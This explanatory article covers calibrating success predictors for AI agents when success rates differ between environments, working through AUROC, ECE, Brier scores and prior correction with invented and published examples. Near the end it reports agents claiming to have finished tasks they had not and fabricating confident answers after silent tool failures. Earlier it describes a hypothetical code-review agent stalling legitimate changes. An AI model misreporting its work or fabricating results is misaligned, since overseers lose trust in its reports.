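# Correcting predictions of AI agents' success when success rates differ between environments

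## What a success predictor reports, and what base rate, ranking and calibration mean

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps. At each step it issues a command or calls a tool, reads the result, and chooses what to do next. Agents fail often enough that the people who run them want to know how likely each attempt is to succeed. A success predictor estimates that probability. Developers usually tune a predictor on attempts whose outcomes they know, then use it in environments where agents may succeed much more or much less often. The probabilities can then be badly wrong, even if the predictor still separates successful attempts from failed ones about as well as before. Statisticians have ways to correct the probabilities, all of which rely on a few quantities that are easy to confuse.

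### Runs, scores and their uses

A run is one attempt by an agent at one task. Its success label is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. For coding tasks, a program can usually assign the label by executing tests. For other tasks, a person or a language model has to judge whether the run succeeded. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) used a language model, which agreed with human experts on 90 to 95% of the runs checked. Errors in the labels affect everything computed from them.

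A run's score is the probability of success that a predictor gives it. The simplest way to get a score is to ask the agent, as *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) did before, during and after runs on software tasks. The confidence an agent states often far exceeds its success rate. Developers can also use the probabilities that a language model assigns to each word or word fragment it writes, averaging them over the last step or the whole run and mapping the average to a score. A trained predictor can use more detail from these token probabilities. Zhang and colleagues computed 48 features from them, such as how they change between steps, and fitted a logistic regression to runs with known labels. Internal probes use the network's activations instead. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) averaged the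 model's final-layer activations at the points where it chose an action, compressed them to 64 numbers, and fitted a logistic model to those.

People use scores to decide how much to trust a run. Kaddour and colleagues describe accepting high-scoring work unchecked and sending low-scoring work to a human reviewer. A score taken partway through could also justify stopping a failing run before it spends more money. Such decisions can depend on the score's exact value or only on how it ranks against other scores. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical team whose code-review agent automatically blocks a change whenever it is more than 85% confident that it has found a bug. After a month, the team discovers that the agent is right only 55% of the time when it claims 90% confidence, and that the rule has stalled dozens of legitimate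 changes. The inaccurate confidence values would have done less damage if the team had acted on the more confident half of the agent's findings and sent the other half to people, because that rule uses only the order of the scores.

### Base rate

The base rate is the share of an agent's runs in an environment that succeed. An environment is a set of tasks, together with the tools and conditions under which the agent attempts them. The base rate depends on both the agent and the environment, so it can vary widely between environments even for the same agent. Mammen and colleagues ran one 14-billion-parameter coding model on three sets of tasks and measured base rates of 71.3% for SQL database queries, 51.0% for Python functions and 33.5% for Bash shell commands.

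The predictors were fitted and calibrated separately for each set. If a team calibrated a predictor on the SQL runs and then used it on the Bash runs, SQL would be the source environment and Bash the target environment.

### Ranking: AUROC

Ten invented runs are enough to show how the remaining measures work (and far too few to evaluate a real predictor).

| Score | Runs | Succeeded | Failed | Share that succeeded | Score minus share |
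|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Four of the ten succeed, so the base rate is 0.4.

Discrimination is how well the scores rank successful runs above failed ones. The usual measure is AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the share of all pairs of one successful and one failed run in which the successful run has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The 4 successes and 6 failures here make 24 pairs. Each of the three successes at 0.9 scores higher than five failures and ties with one, for 5.5 points. The success at 0.5 scores higher than two failures, ties with three and scores lower than one, for 3.5 points. The total is 20 points out of 24, an AUROC of 0.83. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1.

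The half point for ties matters when scores are coarse. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) includes it in its definition, but the formula that Rabanser and colleagues print counts only outright wins, which would give 17/24, or 0.71, on the same ten runs. The two agree when no scores tie, but ties are common in stated confidence because agents often give round numbers.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score in the table leaves it at 0.83, although the runs that had 0.9 now have 0.45 and still succeed three times in four. AUROC estimates are also noisy at the sample sizes that are practical in agent research. With 100 tasks, Kaddour and colleagues obtained an AUROC of 0.62 for one model's forecasts before the run, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 0.75, so the forecasts might have been no better than chance.

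A high AUROC also doesn't show what the ranking is based on. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), Hathidara trained an agent to state a better confidence at each step of a run, then measured how well these confidences ranked steps from successful runs above steps from failed ones. A model given only how far into the run a step came and how long the output was reached AUROCs of 0.787 to 0.855 across three environments, and in two of them it equalled or beat the trained confidence. A predictor may also score well by recognising which tasks are hard, even if it cannot tell a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Whether that is good enough depends on the decision the predictor is used for.

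### Calibration: ECE and the constant predictor

Calibration means that scores match success rates, so 80% of the runs with a score of 0.8 succeed. The scores of the ten runs are too high at every level. Runs at 0.9 succeed 75% of the time, runs at 0.5 succeed 25% of the time, and runs at 0.1 never succeed.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, summarizes such gaps in one number. To compute it, we sort the runs into bins by score, take the absolute difference between the average score and the success frequency in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the runs. With one bin per score level, the ten runs give 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18. The result depends on the choice of bins, because errors in opposite directions cancel if they fall in the same bin. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that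 the number of bins and how their edges are set can change which of two methods scores better.

A larger problem is that a predictor can have a perfect ECE and be useless for deciding which run to check. Suppose it gives all ten runs the score 0.4. Exactly 40% of them succeed, so the ECE is zero. But every success ties with every failure, so the AUROC is 0.5. This is the constant predictor, which always outputs the base rate.

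Mammen and colleagues report a very similar case for a smaller model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, which succeeded on 22.5% of the Bash tasks. Its calibrated token probabilities had an ECE of 0.006 and an AUROC of 0.482, while their internal probe on the same runs had an ECE of 0.042 and an AUROC of 0.650. Choosing between the two by ECE would favor the token probabilities, even though they ranked runs no better than chance.

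### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, so lower is better. Among the ten runs, each success at 0.9 adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the failure at 0.9 adds 0.81. The four runs at 0.5 add 0.25 each whether they succeed or fail, and the two failures at 0.1 add 0.01 each. The sum is 1.86, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.186.

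Squaring the difference has a useful consequence. If a run succeeds with probability $p$ and the predictor gives it the score $s$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-p) + (s-p)^2,$$

which is smallest when $s = p$. A predictor cannot improve its expected Brier score by shading its numbers away from the true probability. Statisticians call a measure with this property a strictly proper scoring rule.

Allan Murphy, a meteorologist, showed in 1973 that the Brier score splits into three parts. Write $w_k$ for the share of runs that have the score $s_k$, $f_k$ for the fraction of those runs that succeed, and $b$ for the base rate. Then

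$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k w_k (s_k - f_k)^2 \;-\; \sum_k w_k (f_k - b)^2 \;+\; b(1-b).$$

The first sum, reliability, is like ECE but with squared differences, and lower is better despite the name. The subtracted sum is resolution, which is large when the score levels separate runs into groups with success frequencies far from the base rate. The last term depends only on the base rate. For the ten runs, the Brier score is 0.036 − 0.090 + 0.240 = 0.186. The constant predictor has zero reliability error and zero resolution, so its Brier score is 0.240. This is worse than the score of the miscalibrated predictor in the table, although the constant predictor has a much better ECE.

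The base-rate term can make comparisons of Brier scores between environments misleading. It peaks at 0.25 when half the runs succeed and falls towards zero as success becomes very common or very rare, so a predictor with no skill gets a better (lower) Brier score when the base rate is far from half. In the DeepSeek results, the token probabilities that ranked Bash runs no better than chance had a Brier score of 0.175, almost exactly the 0.174 that the constant predictor would get at a base rate of 22.5%. On the SQL tasks, where the same model succeeded half the time, the internal probe had an AUROC of 0.788 but a slightly worse Brier score of 0.187. Experimenters can avoid this problem by holding the base rate constant, but someone moving a predictor from one environment to another cannot. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), for example, asked people to pick out abnormal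 blood cells and made exactly half the cells abnormal.

### Odds and Bayes' rule

Correcting a prediction for a changed base rate is simpler with odds than with probabilities. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a probability of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 0.80/0.20 = 4, or four successes for each failure. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, in this case 4/(1 + 4) = 0.80.

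Bayes' rule says how a piece of evidence should change a probability, and in odds form it is a single multiplication:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before the evidence} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence appears when the event is real, divided by how often it appears when the event is not real. Doctors use the rule to interpret test results. *Bayes at the Bedside*, an article on blood markers for multiple sclerosis, gives the example of a patient with a 30% chance of active disease before the test, or odds of 0.43. An elevated marker is 2.7 times as common in patients with active disease as in those without, so an elevated result raises the patient's odds to about 1.16 and the probability to about 54%.

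For a success predictor, the evidence is what the predictor observes about a run, and the odds before the evidence come from the base rate. Take two invented environments: A, the source, with a base rate of 0.80, and B, the target, with a base rate of 0.20. The predictor has three score levels, High, Mid and Low. In both environments, 60% of successful runs land in High, 30% in Mid and 10% in Low, while for failed runs the figures are 10%, 30% and 60%. The likelihood ratio of High is therefore 0.60/0.10 = 6, and for a High run in A the rule gives

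$$\frac{0.80}{0.20} \times \frac{0.60}{0.10} = 4 \times 6 = 24, \qquad \frac{24}{1+24} = 0.96.$$

A Mid result is equally common among successes and failures, so it leaves the odds at 4 and the probability at 0.80. A Low result divides the odds by 6 and lowers the probability to 0.40. So a predictor calibrated in A gives scores of 0.96, 0.80 and 0.40. The 6 in the line above depends on how the predictor sorts runs, and the 4 is A's base rate expressed as odds.

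Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* explains. In natural logarithms, the High line becomes 1.39 + 1.79 = 3.18, which is the log-odds of 0.96. Logistic regression already works on this scale. In Zhang and colleagues' predictor, the weighted sum of features is a log-odds, and the constant in that sum depends partly on how often the runs in the training data succeeded.

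## Why a predictor calibrated on mostly successful runs fails where most runs fail

In environment A, where 80% of runs succeed, the invented predictor's scores of 0.96, 0.80 and 0.40 are exactly right. Suppose a team uses the same predictor, unchanged, in environment B, where 20% of runs succeed. The counts for 1,000 runs in each environment are as follows.

| Level | Score | A: successes | A: failures | A: share that succeeded | B: successes | B: failures | B: share that succeeded |
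|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.96 | 480 | 20 | 0.96 | 120 | 80 | 0.60 |
| Mid | 0.80 | 240 | 60 | 0.80 | 60 | 240 | 0.20 |
| Low | 0.40 | 80 | 120 | 0.40 | 20 | 480 | 0.04 |

The predictor separates successes from failures as well in B as in A. In both environments, it puts 60% of the successes and 10% of the failures in High. But A has only 200 failures, so 20 of them land in High, while B has 800, so 80 do. The score of 0.96 was correct for High runs in A, but it is too high for B, where only 120 of the 200 High runs succeed.

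### Label shift

Statisticians call this label shift, or prior shift. The base rate changes, but the distribution of scores stays the same among successful runs and among failed runs. *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* (Tasche, 2025) uses a stronger condition, which is that the distribution of everything the predictor observes about a case stays the same within each of the two groups. This implies the condition on scores, because the predictor computes its scores from what it observes.

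*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2020) describes the standard example, a classifier that diagnoses a disease from symptoms and works reliably until an outbreak begins. The disease produces the same symptoms during the outbreak, but a larger share of people with those symptoms have it, so the classifier's probabilities are too low. Label shift is a natural assumption here because the disease causes the symptoms.

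Label shift is a less natural assumption for agents, because success doesn't cause an agent's behavior the way a disease causes a fever, and a task's difficulty affects both the behavior and the outcome. Label shift would hold if runs in B failed in the same ways as runs in A, with the same loops and abandoned plans, only more often. It would not hold if B's tasks caused new kinds of failure that the predictor scores like successes. Under covariate shift, where the mix of tasks changes but the chance of success given the predictor's inputs does not, the old scores would still be right.

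### Deriving the correction

Let $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ be the two base rates, and let $L(s)$ be the likelihood ratio of a score $s$. If the predictor is calibrated in A, Bayes' rule gives the odds of success at score $s$ as

$$\text{odds}_A(s) = \frac{\pi_A}{1-\pi_A} \times L(s).$$

Under label shift $L(s)$ is the same in B, so

$$\text{odds}_B(s) = \frac{\pi_B}{1-\pi_B} \times L(s).$$

Dividing the second line by the first removes $L(s)$:

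$$\text{odds}_B(s) = \text{odds}_A(s) \times \frac{\pi_B/(1-\pi_B)}{\pi_A/(1-\pi_A)}.$$

This is prior correction. Nobody has to know the likelihood ratio, because the original score already contains it. Taking logarithms, and writing logit for the log-odds of a probability, we get

$$\text{logit}\,p_B(s) = \text{logit}\,p_A(s) + \text{logit}\,\pi_B - \text{logit}\,\pi_A.$$

From A to B, the overall odds of success fall from 4 to 1/4, a factor of 16, so each score's log-odds fall by the same amount, 2.77. The odds for High fall from 24 to 1.5, a probability of 0.60. The odds for Mid fall from 4 to 0.25, a probability of 0.20, and those for Low fall from 0.67 to 0.042, a probability of 0.04. These probabilities match the success frequencies in the table.

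The same formula often appears in terms of probabilities:

$$p_B = \frac{\frac{\pi_B}{\pi_A}\,p_A}{\frac{\pi_B}{\pi_A}\,p_A + \frac{1-\pi_B}{1-\pi_A}\,(1-p_A)}.$$

For High this is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.16) = 0.60 again. Tasche credits this version to a 2002 paper by Saerens and colleagues, and notes that the special case for logistic regression was known by 1979. In that case, the correction changes only the constant in the weighted sum. Banks use the formula to adjust estimated default probabilities when they expect a different share of borrowers to default.

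We have to multiply the odds, because multiplying the probabilities can give the right average but wrong individual scores. The uncorrected scores average 0.63 in B, so matching the new base rate would take a multiplier of 0.20/0.63, or about 0.32. The scores would become 0.30, 0.25 and 0.13, but High runs actually succeed 60% of the time and Low runs 4% of the time. The problem is worse in the other direction, where a predictor calibrated in B would need a multiplier of 2.17 in A, turning a score of 0.60 into an impossible probability of 1.30. Tasche discusses this method and a version that caps the result at 1. He also makes the broader point that many different adjustments can match a given base rate, so matching it doesn't show that the individual scores are right. We need an assumption about what changed, and prior correction assumes label shift.

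Even a better predictor would need to be adjusted for the target environment's base rate. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) includes a simulated example in which the true probabilities are known exactly. No predictor could improve on these probabilities in the source environment, but they are miscalibrated in the target environment without this adjustment.

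Small errors in the source can also become large ones in the target. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that an error keeps its size in log-odds when the base rate changes, but may grow or shrink as a probability. Suppose the predictor had given High runs 0.98 in A when the true figure was 0.96. A calibration check in A could easily miss that gap of 0.02, but after the correction for B, the score would be 0.75 when the true figure was 0.60.

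The correction also depends on using the right target rate. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) applies the same log-odds shift to a different problem, in which a language model must decide whether to trust a document that conflicts with what it learned in training. The base rate here is the share of documents that are correct. On a test set where one document in four was correct, the ECE was lowest when the assumed share was 0.25 (0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.054 for a Llama model) and rose steadily as the assumed share moved away from it. On a second test set, the true share again gave the lowest ECE, but the ECE stayed high because the label-shift assumption did not hold.

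### Which measures change with the base rate

Comparing the predictor in A and B also requires precision and recall. If a team accepts every run above some score, precision is the share of accepted runs that succeed, and recall is the share of successful runs that the team accepts. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, averages precision over levels of recall. A predictor that gives every run the same score has an AUPRC equal to the base rate.

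| Measure | A | B, uncorrected | B, corrected | B, always 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Success rate | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AUROC | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.500 |
| Precision when accepting High | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.60 | none accepted |
| AUPRC | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.115 | 0.314 | 0.115 | 0.160 |

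AUROC is the same in A and B because it compares the scores of successful runs with those of failed runs, regardless of how many of each there are. Prior correction doesn't change AUROC either, because it keeps the scores in the same order. Recall is also the same in both environments, since accepting High runs catches 60% of the successes in each.

Precision and AUPRC are lower in B even though the predictor ranks runs equally well in both environments. Its AUPRC is 0.93 in A and 0.49 in B, but a predictor with no skill would get 0.80 in A and 0.20 in B. Someone who compared the environments by AUPRC alone might conclude that the predictor had lost its ability to spot successes and retrain it unnecessarily.

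The uncorrected ECE of 0.43 equals the average score minus the success rate, because the scores are too high at every level. The uncorrected Brier score is 0.314, nearly twice the 0.160 the team would get by predicting 0.20 for every run. The predictor contains information about which runs will succeed, but its miscalibration raises the Brier score by more than that information lowers it. Correction reduces the Brier score to 0.115, which is lower than the constant prediction's.

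The corrected Brier score matches the one in A only because base rates of 0.80 and 0.20 are equally far from 0.50. In a third environment with a base rate of 0.50, the same predictor, perfectly corrected, would have a Brier score of 0.161.

A good AUROC is therefore no reason to trust the scores as probabilities. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey similarly warn in *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* that the confidence an agent reports throughout a run can look acceptable by AUROC, AUPRC and several other common measures but be badly scaled for decisions such as when to hand the work to a person.

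### What goes wrong in decisions, and what correction can't fix

Suppose the team in A accepts any run with a score of at least 0.9 and reviews the rest. It accepts the 500 High runs, of which 20, or 4%, fail. If it applies the same rule in B without correcting the scores, it accepts 200 High runs, of which 80, or 40%, fail. That is ten times the failure rate in A, although the scores still imply a 4% chance of failure.

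With corrected scores, the rule accepts no runs in B, because the highest score there is 0.60. This is the right result if the team needs 90% of accepted runs to succeed, because the predictor cannot pick out any group of runs in B that succeeds that often.

This happens because the odds of success start much lower in B. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9. In A, where the odds start at 4, reaching 9 takes a likelihood ratio of 2.25. In B, where they start at 1/4, it takes a likelihood ratio of 36, but the predictor's strongest evidence has a ratio of only 6. The team would need about two independent signals, each as strong as High. Prior correction can't supply them because it adds no new evidence. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would let the team accept the High runs again, but 40% of them would still fail.

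The corrected scores are still useful for other decisions. High runs succeed at three times the base rate, so a team that can only review some of its runs should look for usable work there first. Low runs succeed 4% of the time, which may justify discarding them unread, although their uncorrected score of 0.40 would make them seem worth reviewing.

### Moving from mostly failed runs to mostly successful ones

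A predictor calibrated in B is underconfident in A. It gives the three levels scores of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.04, but runs at those levels succeed 96%, 80% and 40% of the time in A. Its average score there is 0.37, against a success rate of 0.80. The ECE and Brier score are again 0.43 and 0.314 because the two base rates sum to 1.

Underconfident scores lead the team to review or stop runs that would succeed. The rule that accepts scores of at least 0.9 would send all 1,000 runs to reviewers, although half of them are High runs that almost always succeed. A rule that stopped any run scored below 0.5 would do more damage, because it would stop the 500 Mid and Low runs, 320 of which would have succeeded. Multiplying the odds by 16 fixes the scores, and this time the correction lets the team accept runs at the 0.9 threshold.

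### Transfer tests on agent benchmarks

Real environments differ in more than their base rates. Zhang and colleagues, at Salesforce, trained their calibrator, the logistic regression on features of an agent's token probabilities, on one benchmark and tested it on others without retraining. They used eight benchmarks, with 500 tasks from most, 448 from GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and 165 from GAIA (tasks for a general assistant with web access and other tools). The agents ran on GPT-4.1 and, separately, on GPT-4o. Both models are old, so their success rates are a poor guide to those of current agents.

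For every pair of benchmarks, the researchers trained the calibrator on one and applied it to the other, using both all 48 features and a smaller set that the fitting procedure selected. The results below are for GPT-4.1 with the smaller set. HLE (Humanity's Last Exam) contains extremely hard expert questions, and MMLU-Pro is a broad multiple-choice exam. StrategyQA contains questions that require unstated reasoning steps, and SimpleQA contains short factual questions.

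| Trained on | Applied to | ECE | ECE if trained there | AUROC | AUROC if trained there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | HLE | 0.504 | 0.031 | 0.645 | 0.644 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |
| HLE | MMLU-Pro | 0.690 | 0.059 | 0.696 | 0.749 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |

The first row closely resembles the invented example. On HLE, the calibrator from MMLU-Pro ranked runs as well as one trained on HLE itself, but its scores were off by 0.50 on average. The same calibrator did very well on StrategyQA. In the last row, ranking also got worse, and no adjustment for the base rate could repair that part of the loss.

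Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure on HLE to different patterns of reasoning. They argue that MMLU-Pro leads the agent to reason about multiple-choice options, while HLE requires complex planning. They explain the success on StrategyQA by its short answers, which resemble those of MMLU-Pro. But MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, also requires open-ended answers, and the calibrator trained on MMLU-Pro had an ECE of only 0.081 there. That was worse than the 0.048 of a calibrator trained on MATH500, but far better than its result on HLE.

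I think differing base rates explain more of the pattern, though this is an inference.

The transfer tables list ECE, Brier score and AUROC but no success rates, so the rates have to be estimated from the Brier scores. A well-calibrated predictor that ranks runs only moderately well has a Brier score close to $b(1-b)$, the score from always predicting the base rate $b$. Setting the reported Brier score equal to $b(1-b)$ and solving for $b$ gives a rough estimate of the success rate. The equation has two solutions, such as 10% and 90% for HLE. The estimates below use the lower one for HLE, GPQA and GAIA, which are built to be hard, and the higher one for the rest.

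| Benchmark | Brier score if trained there | Estimated success rate | ECE, calibrator from HLE | ECE, calibrator from MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 0.090 | 10% | 0.031 (own) | 0.504 |
| GPQA | 0.213 | 31% | 0.268 | 0.282 |
| GAIA | 0.233 | 37% | 0.297 | 0.204 |
| HotpotQA | 0.182 | 76% | 0.553 | 0.121 |
| SimpleQA | 0.140 | 83% | 0.648 | 0.054 |
| StrategyQA | 0.136 | 84% | 0.644 | 0.028 |
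| MMLU-Pro | 0.117 | 87% | 0.690 | 0.059 (own) |
| MATH500 | 0.070 | 92% | 0.748 | 0.081 |

The estimated success rates could easily be off by several points, and those for GPQA and GAIA by much more. Still, the HLE calibrator's error rises almost in step with the estimated success rate of the benchmark it is applied to, and the MMLU-Pro calibrator's error grows as that rate moves away from 87% in either direction. A mismatch in base rates would produce this pattern and would also explain why StrategyQA and HLE gave such different results.

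Other results don't fit label shift. The calibrator from HotpotQA had an ECE of only 0.129 on HLE, although the estimated success rates are 76% on HotpotQA and 10% on HLE. Its average score on HLE can't have been much above 0.23, so it must have given most of those runs low scores without any correction. Dividing its odds by about 28, the ratio of the odds at these two success rates, would have pushed the scores far too low. A large difference in success rates is therefore not enough to justify the correction.

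Label shift is at best an approximation even for the move from MMLU-Pro to HLE. Tasche shows that a predictor keeps its AUROC under label shift, but the calibrator from MMLU-Pro had an AUROC of 0.749 on MMLU-Pro and 0.645 on HLE. With only about 50 successful runs on HLE, chance could account for some of the drop, but probably not all of it. The results for GPT-4o also suggest that label shift is not the whole explanation. The ECE from MMLU-Pro to HLE was again high, at 0.457, but the AUROC was only 0.545, so the calibrator could barely tell successful HLE runs from failed ones.

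Zhang and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They could have applied prior correction to the transferred scores, or resampled the runs so that both benchmarks had the same success rate. If the ECE had then fallen to near that of a locally trained calibrator, they could have concluded that the difference in success rates was the main problem.

They also trained a general calibrator on seven of the benchmarks together and applied it to GAIA. With the smaller feature set, its ECE was 0.118, better than the 0.142 of a calibrator trained on GAIA. Training on a mixture of easy and hard benchmarks may help by keeping the calibrator from assuming an extreme base rate. But its AUROC was worse, at 0.647 against 0.686, and so was its Brier score, at 0.245 against 0.233. Predicting 0.5 for every run gives a Brier score of 0.25 whatever the success rate, so by that measure the general calibrator was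 barely better than a constant prediction, despite having the best ECE in the comparison.

*Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) tests this more directly by applying prior correction to agent runs. Cao trained a predictor on nine agents' attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, and applied it to a tenth agent's attempts at the same tasks, repeating this until each of the ten agents had been left out of training once. The predictor could stop a run early once it assigned a probability of at least 95% to success or to failure, and Cao compared that probability with how often the prediction was right.

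For predictions of failure, confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.106 on average. Shifting the log-odds using each new agent's true success rate reduced the gap to 0.042. For predictions of success, the gap was already small and fell only from 0.019 to 0.017. The largest errors mostly remained. For confident predictions that GPT-5 mini would succeed, the gap was 0.186 before the correction and 0.142 after it. It remained this large even though Cao used the agent's true success rate, which a team deploying a predictor would first have to measure or estimate.

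## Checking whether the base rate is what changed

Prior correction assumes label shift, but a success rate can fall in other ways. If the target environment simply has harder tasks, the old scores may already be correct. If the agent has started to fail in ways that resemble success, the corrected scores can still be far too high. A team can usually distinguish these cases using labelled runs from the target environment.

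### A harder mix of tasks

A hypothetical predictor's only input is whether a task is easy or hard. It predicts a 0.9 probability of success on easy tasks and 0.2 on hard tasks, and these match the true success rates in both environments. In the source environment, 80% of tasks are easy, so the base rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76. In the target environment, only 20% are easy, so the base rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34.

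A team that looked only at the two base rates would apply prior correction. The overall odds of success fall from 3.17 to 0.52, so the team would divide each score's odds by about 6.1, which turns 0.9 into 0.59 and 0.2 into 0.04. But in the target environment, the agent still succeeds on nine in ten easy tasks and one in five hard tasks, so the original scores have an ECE of zero there. The correction raises it to 0.19.

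This is covariate shift. The average score has already fallen from 0.76 to 0.34 because the predictor's inputs include more hard tasks, and prior correction lowers the scores again for the same reason.

The derivation of prior correction assumes that the likelihood ratio is the same in both environments, which is not true here. In the source environment, easy tasks make up 95% of the successes and 33% of the failures, a likelihood ratio of 2.8. In the target environment, they make up 53% of the successes and 3% of the failures, a ratio of 17.5. The base-rate odds fall by a factor of 6.1 and the likelihood ratio rises by the same factor, so by Bayes' rule the odds of success on an easy task stay at 9.

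*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues, 2022) explains that the two kinds of shift need different remedies. A developer can correct for label shift by adjusting the probabilities with Bayes' theorem, and for covariate shift by retraining the predictor with more weight on the source examples that resemble the target's. Retraining this way helps if the predictor was fitted mostly to easy tasks and is inaccurate on hard ones. The predictor in this example is accurate on both, so it needs no change.

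Real predictors capture only part of a task's difficulty, so their scores usually fall part of the way to the right level without correction. Applying the full prior correction then lowers them too far.

### Failures that look like successes

Suppose environments A and B still have base rates of 0.80 and 0.20, and successful runs in B still fall in High, Mid and Low 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Failed runs in B, however, now fall in those bands 30%, 40% and 30% of the time, instead of 10%, 30% and 60%. The counts for 1,000 runs in B are as follows.

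| Level | Successes | Failures | Share that succeeded | Score before correction | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 120 | 240 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Mid | 60 | 320 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Low | 20 | 240 | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

The correction uses the true base rate and still gives High runs a score of 0.60, when only a third of them succeed. A team that accepted High runs because of that score would expect 40% of them to fail, but 67% would. Low runs succeed about twice as often as their corrected score implies. A High score is weaker evidence of success than it was, because its likelihood ratio has fallen from 6 to 2, and knowing the base rate more precisely wouldn't reveal that change.

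The change is also hard to notice from the scores alone. The average uncorrected score drops only from 0.80 in A to 0.75 in B, while the success rate falls by three quarters.

### When agents' failures keep their old scores

Label shift is most plausible when the target environment has more impossible tasks of a kind already found in the source environment. Suppose some tasks in A fail because a file is missing, and the agent searches for it, repeats itself and gives up. Adding 3,000 such tasks to 1,000 runs in A would give 800 successes and 3,200 failures, a success rate of 0.20, which matches B's base rate. The successes would be the same runs as before, and the new failures would look like the old ones.

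Even here, the correction works only if the added failures are distributed across scores like A's failures. If half of A's failures were obvious dead ends and half were subtle bugs, adding only dead ends would make the typical failure easier to spot. Runs with high scores would then succeed more often than their corrected scores predict.

New tools are more likely to break the assumption. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model, either web search or a code interpreter and asked it to state its confidence in each answer. They tested search on factual questions and code on mathematics problems, first prompting the model to use the tool and then training it to do so with reinforcement learning. The table shows the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three settings.

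| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | web search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | web search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident. Under label shift, the average score among failures would have stayed the same. Prior correction would work especially poorly on the search results for NQ. Accuracy there rose from 15.5% without the tool to 43.1% after training, so the correction would have raised every score, including those of wrong answers, which search had already raised.

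Xuan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from feedback. Faulty code often produces an error message, while a search nearly always returns something, whether or not it answers the question. That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it because it didn't test search on the mathematics problems or code on the factual questions. The model is also far smaller than the models in current agents, so the size of the effect may be different for them. Still, a team that calibrated stated confidence on coding tasks should not assume that the same confidence means the same thing on research tasks.

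Silent tool failures can produce convincing failures too. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, a 2026 experiment with six models, the experimenters broke agents' tools in 1,920 trials. The agents treated the fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the normal format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so 58.8% overstates how often they noticed the fault. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that 6 to 26% of runs with a tool fault ended in a confident fabrication. According to *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), the fabrication rate depends almost entirely on whether the tool's response shows the failure. If the tools in A report their errors and those in B return stale or empty data, B will probably have more failures that score High.

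Task difficulty can also change how failures look. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined failed runs on AppWorld, a set of tasks involving personal apps. Among agents designed to signal when they had finished, 75.8% of failures were false successes, in which the agent reported completing a task but had not. The rate varied from 13% to 89% between models and was higher on easier tasks, where agents claimed to be done after little exploration. A predictor that relies on the agent's closing message would therefore detect failures less reliably on easy tasks than on hard ones. Moving to harder tasks would then change both the base rate and the scores it gives failed runs.

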